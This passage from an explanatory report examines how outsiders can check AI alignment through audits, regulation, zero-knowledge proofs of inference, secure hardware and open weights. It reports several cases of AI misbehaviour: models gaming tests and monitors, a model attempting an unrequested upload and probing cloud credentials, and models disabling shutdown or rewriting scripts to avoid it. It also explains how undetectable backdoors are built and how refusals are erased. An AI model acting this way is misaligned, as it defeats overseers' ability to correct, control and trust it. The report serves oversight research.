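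Random assignment is also harder to copy, because Gujarat had hundreds of plants that needed much the same readings, while the United States has about half a dozen leading developers. An outsider may need months inside one of them to learn what its experienced researchers know. Auditors who changed companies every year would be less likely to grow too friendly with the staff, but they would keep leaving just as they became useful. Brundage and colleagues prefer engagements of several years at the higher levels, with several teams involved.

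Central payment looks more practical. The money could come from a charge on all developers, from a regulator, or from insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of these because there is so little evidence on how well they work, but they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026. Central payment wouldn't remove all bias. In the experiments with buyers' and sellers' agents, even those paid a flat fee favored their own client. And METR, which is funded by donations, still depends on developers for access.

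### Who checks the auditors?

Financial auditing offers a partial model. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002. This private non-profit decides who may audit publicly traded companies, investigates bad audits and fines the auditors responsible. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. It could take away an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

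The board does something like the repeat visits in Gujarat, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator told Congress that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but the law didn't require it. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

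AI also has a shortage of auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that the specialist organizations had only a few hundred full-time staff between them. Many experts own shares in the companies they would audit. The paper suggests that lead auditors shouldn't own any, and that people who recently left a developer should work only on narrow technical parts of an audit.

Governments could do the audits themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on one developer's plan for regulation, points out that there are only about five leading developers, so a government-run system could be faster and more independent than a private auditing industry built from nothing. But that independence isn't guaranteed. Staff at the US government's AI testing center, an independent part of the Commerce Department, were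 recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Government auditors may be afraid of displeasing a president who wants American companies to win, just as private auditors may be afraid of losing a client.

### What developers have to show now

No law yet in force in the United States requires a developer to let an outsider audit its models for alignment. The rules and promises that come closest differ a good deal in who gets to see the evidence:

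| Rule | Who shows what to whom | Does it reach alignment? | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Signatories open their models to independent evaluators and report to the EU's AI Office | Yes, as a possible cause of losing control of a model | The company can't rely on the code to show that it obeys the EU's AI Act, which carries fines |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days | Only where misalignment could cause a catastrophe | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
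| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours | Much as in California | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large developers undergo a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028 | Depends on what the auditors examine | The developer has broken state law |
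| White House accord (voluntary) | An outside auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board | Yes, by name | No penalty |

The European code currently requires the most outside testing. Its signatories must have their models independently evaluated, including after a model goes on sale, unless they can't find anyone qualified. Few evaluators are qualified, so that exception could matter a lot. In return, the EU presumes that signatories are complying with its AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January.

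California's law requires developers to say how much they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. It also bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so it can't punish a developer that is sincerely and reasonably mistaken about its model.

Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring audits, but the first are more than a year away. If the auditors check each developer against its own safety framework, a developer with a vague framework will find the audit easy to pass.

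Like the European code, the White House accord mentions alignment directly. President Trump and the heads of the six companies (the other three are Meta, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX) signed it on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company should have controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and a committee of independent directors that oversees all of this.

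Under this wording, the outside auditor assesses the company's monitoring, not whether the model is aligned. The auditor could truthfully report that every control worked as designed even if a misaligned model had learned to behave well under those controls. Confirming that the controls work would still be useful, since they may catch a misaligned model that hides its misbehavior poorly.

The accord originally had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists those that the companies agreed to in December:

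| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline. An auditor hired on December 31 would have a month before the board committee met, which is enough time for an AAL-1 audit at best.

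The accord has no means of enforcement either. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and defended self-policing by saying the models are so complex that it is very hard for outsiders to get into them. Complexity is a fair argument for using developers' expertise, but it also makes their mistakes harder to notice. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". The text leaves open whether its measures could later become law.

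Critics have focused on how much the accord leaves to the companies. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that they can define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Some auditors who might get the work are also worried. Avani Desai, who runs a company that sells AI audits, asks who will audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), by another professional auditor, warns that careless auditors will undercut careful ones unless the profession has rules. Both auditors have a commercial interest in rules that favor established firms. But plants in Gujarat did buy audits for less than an honest one would have cost, even though auditors there had to be certified.

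Companies could make their first audits much more believable without waiting for a law. Each could publish the auditor's name, how it chose and paid the auditor, the level of assurance, anything it refused to show the auditor, and whether the auditor may publish its own conclusions. None of this would help an attacker or a rival. A company that is confident in its model should find this easy to disclose, and outsiders could reasonably ask why if it didn't.

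## Can a property of a model be proved without revealing its weights?

Suppose an auditor spends months testing a model and reports that it behaves well. A week later, customers using a model with the same name can't tell from the replies alone whether they come unaltered from the model the auditor tested. The company may have retrained the model since, a routing service that passes on customers' requests may have substituted a cheaper one, or an attacker may be tampering with the replies. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, points out that outside evaluators also can't tell whether the model they tested is the one the company is running.

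Publishing the weights would let anyone compare the two models, but most leading developers keep their weights secret. Developers can use cryptography to prove some facts about their weights without publishing them.

### Fixing the weights without showing them

A cryptographic commitment is a published fingerprint that fixes a set of weights without revealing them. The simplest kind uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different string. Nobody knows how to find two files with the same string, so a company that has published its weights' string can't later pass off different weights as the originals. People also can't work back from the string to the weights.

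Even a commitment alone would be useful. An auditor on a company's premises could compute a fingerprint of the weights it tested and include the fingerprint in its report. In a later dispute, a court could order the company to produce matching weights. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests requiring developers to commit every checkpoint (each saved version of a model in training) to at least one independent body. The developer then couldn't secretly change that body's list of versions.

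A changed fingerprint doesn't show how much the weights have changed, because a harmless fix alters it as much as a complete replacement does. A commitment would show when the model changed, but someone would still have to decide whether the change called for a new audit.

### Proving a single answer

A commitment also doesn't show that the company is using the committed weights. For that, it has to prove that those weights produced a particular reply. Call the weights $w$, the input $x$, the reply $y$ and the commitment $c$, and let $f$ be the published procedure for running the model. The company proves that it knows weights $w$ for which

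$$\mathrm{Commit}(w)=c\quad\text{and}\quad f(w,x)=y.$$

The checker sees $c$, $x$, $y$ and $f$, but not the weights $w$. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the checker that the statement is true and reveals nothing else about the weights.

This may sound impossible, since the obvious way to check a reply is to run the model, and that requires the weights. But checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Most of the work in running a language model consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices $A$ and $B$ takes a billion multiplications by the ordinary method. If someone claims that the answer is $D$, a checker can pick a random list $r$ of 1,000 numbers and test whether

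$$A(Br)=Dr,$$

which takes only three million. A correct $D$ always passes. If even one entry is wrong, and the checker drew each number in $r$ from a billion possibilities, $D$ passes at most one time in a billion. The person who supplied $D$ can't prepare for the test without knowing $r$ in advance.

In this example the checker still has to see $A$ and $B$. A zero-knowledge proof combines random tests of this kind with commitments, so that the checker doesn't have to see the weights. Roughly, it works like this:

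1. The company runs the model on $x$ and records every step of the calculation.
2. It commits to the record, as it did to the weights, so that it can't alter the record later.
3. It derives the random-looking numbers for the tests from a hash of those commitments. It can't choose convenient numbers, because changing the record would change them too.
4. It works out the answers to the tests and adds random masking to hide the weights.
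5. The checker derives the same test numbers and confirms that the answers fit together. If any step of the calculation was wrong, they almost certainly won't.

Cryptographers call a compact proof of this type a zkSNARK. The company can produce it without the checker's help, so anyone can check the same proof later.

The user also has to know the whole input for this to work. Companies often add hidden instructions before a customer's message, and those are part of $x$. A company that wants to keep them secret would have to commit to them as well. Otherwise, it could change the instructions and make a well-behaved model behave badly without changing its weights.

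### From single answers to a test score

Now take a test set $T$ of $n$ questions and a published rule $g$ for marking the answers. If the company proves that the committed weights produced each answer $y_i$, anyone can work out the score:

$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}g(x_i,y_i),\quad\text{where}\quad y_i=f(w,x_i).$$

The proofs then establish that the committed model scored $s$ on $T$. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) showed in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* how to package such proofs into a certificate that a model with private weights reached a stated level of accuracy or fairness on public inputs. They demonstrated the method on a sample of real-world models.

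A certificate like this can still mislead if the rules of the test are loose. The company has to commit to its weights before it sees the questions, or it could train the model on those questions. Outsiders need the full list of questions so they can notice a missing answer. If an AI model grades the answers, like the automated monitor in OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, the company also has to commit to the grading model and prove that the verdicts came from that model.

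Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give a good answer once and a bad one the next time. A company that controls the random numbers could rerun the model until it got an answer it liked, then truthfully prove that the committed weights had produced it. A model that misbehaves half the time has a 99.9% chance of behaving well at least once in ten tries. To prevent this, the random numbers have to come from outside the company, after it has committed to the weights.

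### Anthropic's FlashProve

Proofs like these used to be far too slow for large language models. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a provider can commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it.

The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. Maverick's weights are public, so other researchers can repeat the test, although the method is mainly useful for models whose weights are secret. Maverick is a "mixture of experts" model. In many of its layers, a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to one of 128 specialist parts, and every token also passes through a shared part. Each token therefore uses only about 17 billion of the weights. FlashProve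 saves work by proving only the calculations the model performed, and it also proves that the router chose correctly without revealing which specialists it chose.

孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, goes through the technical report in detail, and Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, adds figures from the published code. The main results, all from a single Nvidia H100 chip and 24 processor cores, were:

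| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Proving one request on its own | 58 seconds |
| Proving 24 requests together | About 223 seconds, or 110 tokens a second |
| Chip time compared with running the model normally | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | About 19 MB |
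| Checking a proof, without the weights or a graphics chip | 17 seconds |

An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. The times aren't directly comparable because VerInf ran on a different machine and its task was set up differently. But its proof was 93.6 GB, about 5,000 times as large as FlashProve's, and machine speed doesn't affect proof size.

The speed of 110 tokens a second counts all tokens in the request, including the prompt. In the main test, each proof covered only the first token of the reply and showed that the model gave it the highest probability. The team also tried checking every token of the reply and found no measurable difference in the time needed. The speed was about 39 tokens a second if only those reply tokens are counted.

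Proving all 54,218 coding tasks in OpenAI's replay would be affordable if each task fitted into 1,024 tokens. A single H100 could make the proofs in about six days, and they would take up about a terabyte. But FlashProve can't handle requests longer than 1,024 tokens, which is well under a thousand words of English, and coding tasks are usually far longer. This limit will probably rise. In August, a start-up called Attestable announced a system with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, though the company called its speed figures alpha results.

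FlashProve also needs a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers. The team made one from a public copy of Maverick that somebody else had compressed to 4 bits per weight. Providers usually run models with a different kind of arithmetic, and small differences in rounding can change which word the model ranks highest. A provider would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers, or the proofs might not match the replies.

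### Would anyone pay for the proofs?

At 70 to 95 times the normal computing cost, no company is likely to prove every reply. It wouldn't have to, because FlashProve can make a proof after the customer has received the reply, working from a stored record. An outsider could pick one request in every 1,000 at random and ask for proofs of those. This would add 7% to 10% to the company's computing bill. If the company had used a different model for 1% of requests, the chance of catching it at least once in 500 spot checks would be

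$$1-0.99^{500}\approx 0.993,$$

or 99.3%. If it had done so for only one request in a million, the same 500 checks would have a 0.05% chance of catching it. Spot checks would therefore be good at exposing a company that swapped models to save money, and poor at exposing one that did so for a few chosen customers.

A proof produced after a reply is sent may also come too late. A customer may already have acted on a reply that an attacker altered, and nobody can take back leaked information.

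Anthropic also suggests using FlashProve to prove that a model tried to do something and failed. Before releasing software, for example, a company could prove that a particular model had spent at least a million tokens looking for security holes in it and had found none. At 39 tokens a second, the proofs would take one chip about seven hours. Something similar might work for alignment tests in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving. The proof would show how much effort the investigating model had made, but readers would still have to judge whether it was good at provoking misbehavior.

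For now, FlashProve is a research project. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of it as "intermediate progress", and *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor any other developer plans to deploy it.

### Who checks the proof system?

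Claude helped to build FlashProve, so outsiders have good reason to ask whether they can trust the code. Constantin reports that Anthropic wrote the main security guarantees as proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics, because Claude's choices can be hard for people to audit. The Lean proofs cover three properties of the proofs FlashProve produces: honest proofs pass, proofs of false statements fail except with negligible probability, and no proof reveals anything about the weights. The Lean proofs make up about 95% of the published files, according to 杨 (2026) in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*.

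FlashProve has two programs for checking proofs. One, written in Lean, is slow but comes with a mathematical guarantee about what it will accept. The other, written in C++, is fast enough for everyday use and agreed with the Lean version on every test proof. But Pogorelec notes that Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, Lean proofs and working code describe exactly the same system, so people still have to read the Lean statements and check that they mean what they should.

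Nobody has formally verified the program that makes the proofs. This should worry Anthropic more than its customers, because a bug in that program could cause a proof to leak information about the weights but can't make a sound checking program accept a false statement.

### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a cheaper way to show which model ran. It is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. It works roughly like this:

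1. The company loads the model and the software that runs it into the protected area.
2. The hardware takes a fingerprint of what the company has loaded.
3. The hardware signs a certificate containing the fingerprint, with a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. An outsider checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one that the company or an auditor has published.

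The computer then runs the model more or less as usual instead of proving every multiplication, so this approach takes much less computation. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that customers can check the certificate before they send a prompt, and that public logs can let auditors check later what ran on a given day.

Secure hardware can also keep test questions secret from the company. With FlashProve, the company has to run the model on each question, so it sees the questions and could train its next model on them. In a trusted execution environment, the auditor can supply the questions and the company can supply the weights without either having to see the other's input. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks this way. The hardware would sign the result along with the fingerprints of the model, the test and the marking software.

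But outsiders then have to trust whoever designed and made the chips and looks after their keys, as *Attestable Audits* acknowledges. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, adds that these systems usually give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. This matters because the company being examined often has the machines in its own building. The hardware also typically can't yet run the largest models at a practical speed, since their weights take up several terabytes of memory.

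Recent experience with smaller AI providers is a reason for caution about hardware certificates. In 2026 the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts and watched whether anyone used them. OpenRouter, a routing service, then disconnected three providers. Miller writes that one of them was apparently Phala, which serves models only from secure hardware. Three providers is a very small sample, and the episode doesn't show that the hardware failed. A certificate can accurately describe the software inside the protected area even if a secret leaks from somewhere else.

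An auditor who is allowed to use the weights can more simply rerun some of the company's requests and compare the replies. The replies often differ even when the company has been honest, because chips round numbers slightly differently each time. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues developed a method called Token-DiFR that helps tell this harmless noise from tampering by comparing each token with what a trusted copy of the model predicts. The method needs no new mathematics or special chips, but everyone else has to trust the auditor.

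### How much does knowing the model's identity help?

The value of all this depends on how likely a swap is. In the earlier example, a pass in a good test raised an outsider's confidence that a model was aligned from 50% to 90%. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company is running some other model, about which the outsider knows nothing. Confidence in the model that customers are using is then

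$$0.9\times 0.90+0.1\times 0.50=0.86,$$

or 86%, and proof of its identity raises this to 90%. If a swap is as likely as not, the proof raises confidence from 70% to 90%. Proof is therefore worth most for companies that outsiders trust least. It may also be worth more to a customer who buys through an unknown reseller than to one who buys directly from the developer.

A company could also pass an identity check and still mislead people. Volkswagen could truthfully have proved that its diesel cars ran the same test-detecting software in the laboratory as on the road. An AI model that recognizes alignment tests can likewise behave well only during them, while using the same weights in tests and in everyday use. If enough misaligned models can pass this way that a pass raises confidence in alignment only to 61%, even a flawless proof that the deployed model is the one tested, and that it earned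 the reported score, would not raise confidence further.

### Why alignment itself can't be proved

It would be better to prove that the model is aligned than that it got a certain score. The statement would have to look something like this:

$$\text{for every input }x,\quad f(w,x)\text{ is what an aligned model would do.}$$

Nobody knows how to express mathematically the claim that a model's behavior is aligned. A computer can check whether a reply contains a certain word or whether a program deletes a file, but whether deleting the file was aligned depends on what the user wanted, and perhaps on what the user would have said if asked. A developer could instead prove something precise, such as "the monitor raises no flag", but that proof would only be about the monitor's output, and a model that had learned to fool the monitor would also satisfy it.

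The words "for every input" are a problem even with a perfect definition. If a model has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the number of possible inputs exactly 1,024 tokens long is

$$200{,}000^{1024}\approx 10^{5428}.$$

FlashProve proves one of these at a time. A million proofs would leave almost all the others unchecked, including any that set off a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that makes a model misbehave when triggered. For some very small neural networks, such as experimental ones for avoiding aircraft collisions, researchers have proved statements about every input in a given range by reasoning about the network's structure instead of trying each input. Those networks had a few hundred artificial neurons each, and the researchers had a precise definition of a wrong answer. Language models are vastly larger, and researchers have no such definition for them.

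Zero-knowledge proofs might still help with alignment, because in principle they can cover any calculation on the weights, not just the one that produces a reply. Outsiders currently have to trust a developer's reports of a model's internal activity. A developer could instead commit to its weights, let outsiders choose the scenarios, and prove what a published measuring procedure found. It could also prove how the model behaved when the developer suppressed the internal signs that it recognized a test. FlashProve doesn't do this, and the proofs would be only as informative as the measurements. But researchers could test the procedure on open-weight models with planted faults to learn how often it misses one before relying on it for a model whose weights they can't see.

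## Does publishing the weights make alignment checkable?

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and look inside it, so its developer doesn't need proofs that avoid revealing the weights. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that most Chinese developers release their models this way.

With the weights, an outsider can do four things that a paid interface allows only partly or not at all:

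- Repeat a test exactly, because a downloaded file doesn't change.
- Inspect and alter the model's internal activity as it runs.
- Retrain the model to see what surfaces.
- Go on testing without permission. A company can close a critic's account, but it can't take back a file that people have downloaded.

Altering internal activity may be the most useful of these for checking alignment. In the earlier example, 56% of misaligned models recognized a test and behaved well, so a pass raised an outsider's confidence only from 50% to 61%. Suppose the outsider suppresses the internal signs of recognition, and this works on half of those models. The share of misaligned models that pass falls from 60% to about 35%, and a pass then raises confidence to

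$$\frac{0.5\times 0.95}{0.5\times 0.95+0.5\times 0.35}\approx 0.73,$$

or 73%.

In one example of retraining, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained copies of 12 open models on insecure computer code and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B consistently became more misaligned in general. This test measures how easily bad training can make a model misaligned, so it doesn't show that either model was misaligned before the retraining.

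### What outsiders have found

Chinese developers train their models to avoid or deny politically sensitive facts. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tried to get two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models to state facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. They picked 90 questions that one of the models often answered falsely and used an uncensored model to compile more than 1,500 facts that good answers might contain. The Qwen models occasionally gave true answers, which suggests that they contained the knowledge and had learned to suppress it.

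Three methods worked best for getting the model to answer truthfully: dropping the usual chat format and having it continue a piece of text, showing it 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions, and retraining it on general examples of honesty. The strongest methods also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but none removed every falsehood. To detect lies, the researchers could ask the model whether its answer was true, which worked almost as well as asking an uncensored model. Reading the model's internal activity was about as accurate and took less computation. So the weights helped mainly by letting the researchers control the exact input and retrain the model, and the researchers learned little more from its internal activity.

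Censorship is a borderline case of misalignment, because the developers intended it, though most users presumably didn't. But the study shows outsiders can uncover knowledge a developer has trained a model to withhold.

Government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have found similar behavior. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, so someone who tested it only in English would have missed most of the problem. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains that CAISI ran the weights on its own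 computers, so the censorship seemed to be in the model itself and not in a filter around it. CAISI isn't neutral. In the announcement from its parent agency, NIST, the US commerce secretary said the report showed that "American AI dominates". But anyone who doubts the findings can download the same models and test them.

In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere found that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, another Alibaba model, had tried to upload a file to a storage server in Beijing when asked to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. According to Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, the model had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools before it tried the upload. The upload failed because the sandbox had no internet connection.

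The model did this in fewer than one call in 100,000. At that rate, a tester would need at least 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing it once. When Cohere reran the same prompt, the model behaved normally. Cohere then gave the model the beginning of its own earlier command and had it write the rest hundreds of times. Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, reports that in 23% to 36% of these attempts, the model tried to access an address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys.

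Cohere said Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model tried to upload a file, but it couldn't tell whether the behavior was deliberate or left over from training. Researchers who spoke to TechCrunch thought a leftover was more likely, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026). Cohere also sells competing models, so it has an interest in alarming Alibaba's customers. Alibaba had not responded to reporters at the time. But other researchers could investigate without Alibaba's cooperation, because people had downloaded the model more than three million times, according to KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026).

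Outsiders can also find serious faults without the weights. Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety group, tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash through the public interface, with no help from the company. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that in 39% of tests, the model disabled the shutdown software when warned that shutdown was imminent. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure was 2%.

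### Backdoors that tests can't find

Even full access to a model can't always reveal a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a classifier that decides which loans to approve. The company could secretly design the classifier so that a tiny change to any application, such as to the last digits of the amount requested, would get it approved. How well the company can hide the backdoor depends on whether the bank can only query the model or can also see its weights.

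If the bank can only query the model, the company can hide a backdoor in any classifier. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with a matching public key can check:

1. The company creates a secret key and a public key.
2. It adds a small checker, containing the public key, to the finished model.
3. The checker treats each input as a message with a signature attached. If the signature is invalid, as it almost always is, the original model answers.
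4. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model and gives whatever answer the company wants.

Suppose each message has exactly one valid signature, 256 bits long. A tester who guesses at random then has one chance in $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$, of setting off the backdoor. No efficient method does meaningfully better if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography assumes they exist. A tester who could read the weights might notice the signature checker, which the construction doesn't try to hide, but still couldn't find an input that sets off the backdoor.

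Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a backdoor can be undetectable to a tester who sees all the weights, but only for two simple kinds of network. One is a Random Fourier Feature network, which has a single hidden layer of random numbers that nobody trains. It sorts an input $x$ into one of two categories according to whether this sum is positive or negative:

$$\sum_i w_i\cos\bigl(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\bigr)$$

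Training sets only the $w_i$, while the $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random. A dishonest company can pick a secret list of numbers $k$ and draw the $g_i$ so that each $g_i\cdot k$ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. This reverses the sign of each cosine and so of the whole sum, and the model gives the opposite answer. To everyone else the $g_i$ look random. Telling the difference would require solving problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are infeasible to solve, and rely on them for encryption meant to resist quantum computers.

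The other kind is a network with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The proof for these networks depends on a different assumption, that certain hidden patterns in random data are infeasible to find.

Large language models belong to neither kind. Developers train all of their many layers, and that training might destroy a backdoor hidden in the random starting numbers. For this reason, Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept. It shows that having the weights doesn't guarantee that a tester can find a backdoor, but not that a language model can contain one this well hidden.

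A newer and more encouraging result comes from *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), which studies backdoors planted only through the labels on training examples. Most of the backdoors that researchers have studied in language models are of this kind. The paper proves that a tester with the weights and as many labeled examples of the trigger as the attacker used can repeat the attacker's training and reconstruct the rule that sets off the backdoor. But a tester who has never seen the backdoor in action won't have those examples. A developer also controls the whole training process, so it could write a backdoor directly into the weights, which the proof doesn't cover.

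These results matter most to people who suspect a developer of bad faith. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models can differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. If a developer is sincerely mistaken about its model, any misalignment arose by accident rather than being planted, and the proofs don't settle whether outsiders with the weights could find it.

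### What the weights leave out

A model's weights don't reveal its training data, and few developers publish that data. Without it, outsiders often can't tell whether a model behaves well in a test because it saw similar tests in training. The programmer Simon Willison points out that they also can't rule out that a model would add backdoors to the code it writes. Even the data wouldn't always be enough, since a tester who has the training data for the Random Fourier Feature network still can't detect its backdoor.

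The product people use also includes more than the weights. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, to test its V4 Pro model with and without the company's external safety filters. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that the model rewrote scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of relevant cases without the filters and 12% with them. Testing only the weights would therefore overestimate the problem in DeepSeek's own service, while testing only the service would underestimate it in downloaded copies. Both figures should be treated with caution because the model often recognized this kind of test.

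Methods for reading a model's internals are also incomplete. Researchers can find patterns that correspond to particular concepts, such as honesty or refusal, but they can't yet list everything a large model has learned or identify its goals this way. Publishing the weights lets more people work on these methods.

### What release costs

A developer can't undo the release of a model's weights. If Alibaba fixed the fault that Cohere found, people could still use the faulty copies they already had. Faults can also spread to models that others build from the original. By March 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen, according to Luong.

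Anyone with the weights can also remove a model's safeguards. One technique finds the pattern of internal activity behind refusals and erases it. Casademunt and colleagues tested this as a way to get more honest answers, using altered versions of both models that other people had already published. Criminals can use the same versions to get help that the originals would refuse. British and American government testers found in July that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone directs it and gives it a way in. Publishing the weights also helps defenders, who can run the model privately to look for security flaws in their own systems.

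Releasing the weights also costs the developer money, because a license as permissive as DeepSeek's lets a rival sell access to the model without having paid to train it.

This is one reason why the strongest models are closed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research that found open models to be 6 to 12 months behind. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open model when it came out in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. In the July test, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Outsiders therefore can't check the models that could do the most damage if misaligned as thoroughly as they can check models that are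 months behind. The alignment of open models still matters because many people run them without monitoring.

### Options short of full release

A developer can give outsiders some of the benefits of open weights without publishing its newest model:

| Option | What outsiders can do | What the developer keeps | What outsiders give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected researchers use the weights on the developer's computers | Inspect and retrain the model, possibly before launch | Control of every copy | Testing without permission |
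| A paid interface with more controls | Fix the version, write the exact input and record some internal activity | The weights | Unlimited retraining, and certainty about which model is running |
| Publishing the weights once the model is out of date | Everything that open weights allow | Most of its commercial lead | Results in time for the launch |

A developer might pick friendly researchers, just as it might pick a friendly auditor. An interface with more controls would be open to critics too. Some of the best methods in the censorship study could have been run through such an interface, because they required control of the input but not the weights.

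DeepSeek now decides model by model whether to release weights. Under a policy it published on December 3, 2026, approval to offer a model online no longer counts as approval to release its weights (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). Before releasing any weights, DeepSeek will test the model without external filters for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation and loss of control. If the model is weaker than the best open model in an area, the standard procedure applies. If it matches or beats the best open model, an ethics committee must approve the release. If it reaches the level of leading closed models, DeepSeek must also show that it is safely below a critical threshold. But the company doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of that safety margin, so outsiders may again have to take its word for the safety of its strongest models.

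Closed developers could apply a similar comparison to their old models. Once GLM-5.2 was public, releasing the weights of GPT-5.2 would probably have given attackers little they didn't already have, unless GPT-5.2 was much stronger in some dangerous area. The release might have shown competitors how OpenAI builds its models, which is a real drawback. But outsiders could have compared the old system card with the model and counted the faults OpenAI had missed. If OpenAI had published a fingerprint of the weights at launch, outsiders could also have confirmed that the released model was the one originally launched.

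## What can the public reasonably rely on?

People who never read a system card still have to decide whether to use AI and how to vote on it, so they depend on what experts tell them.

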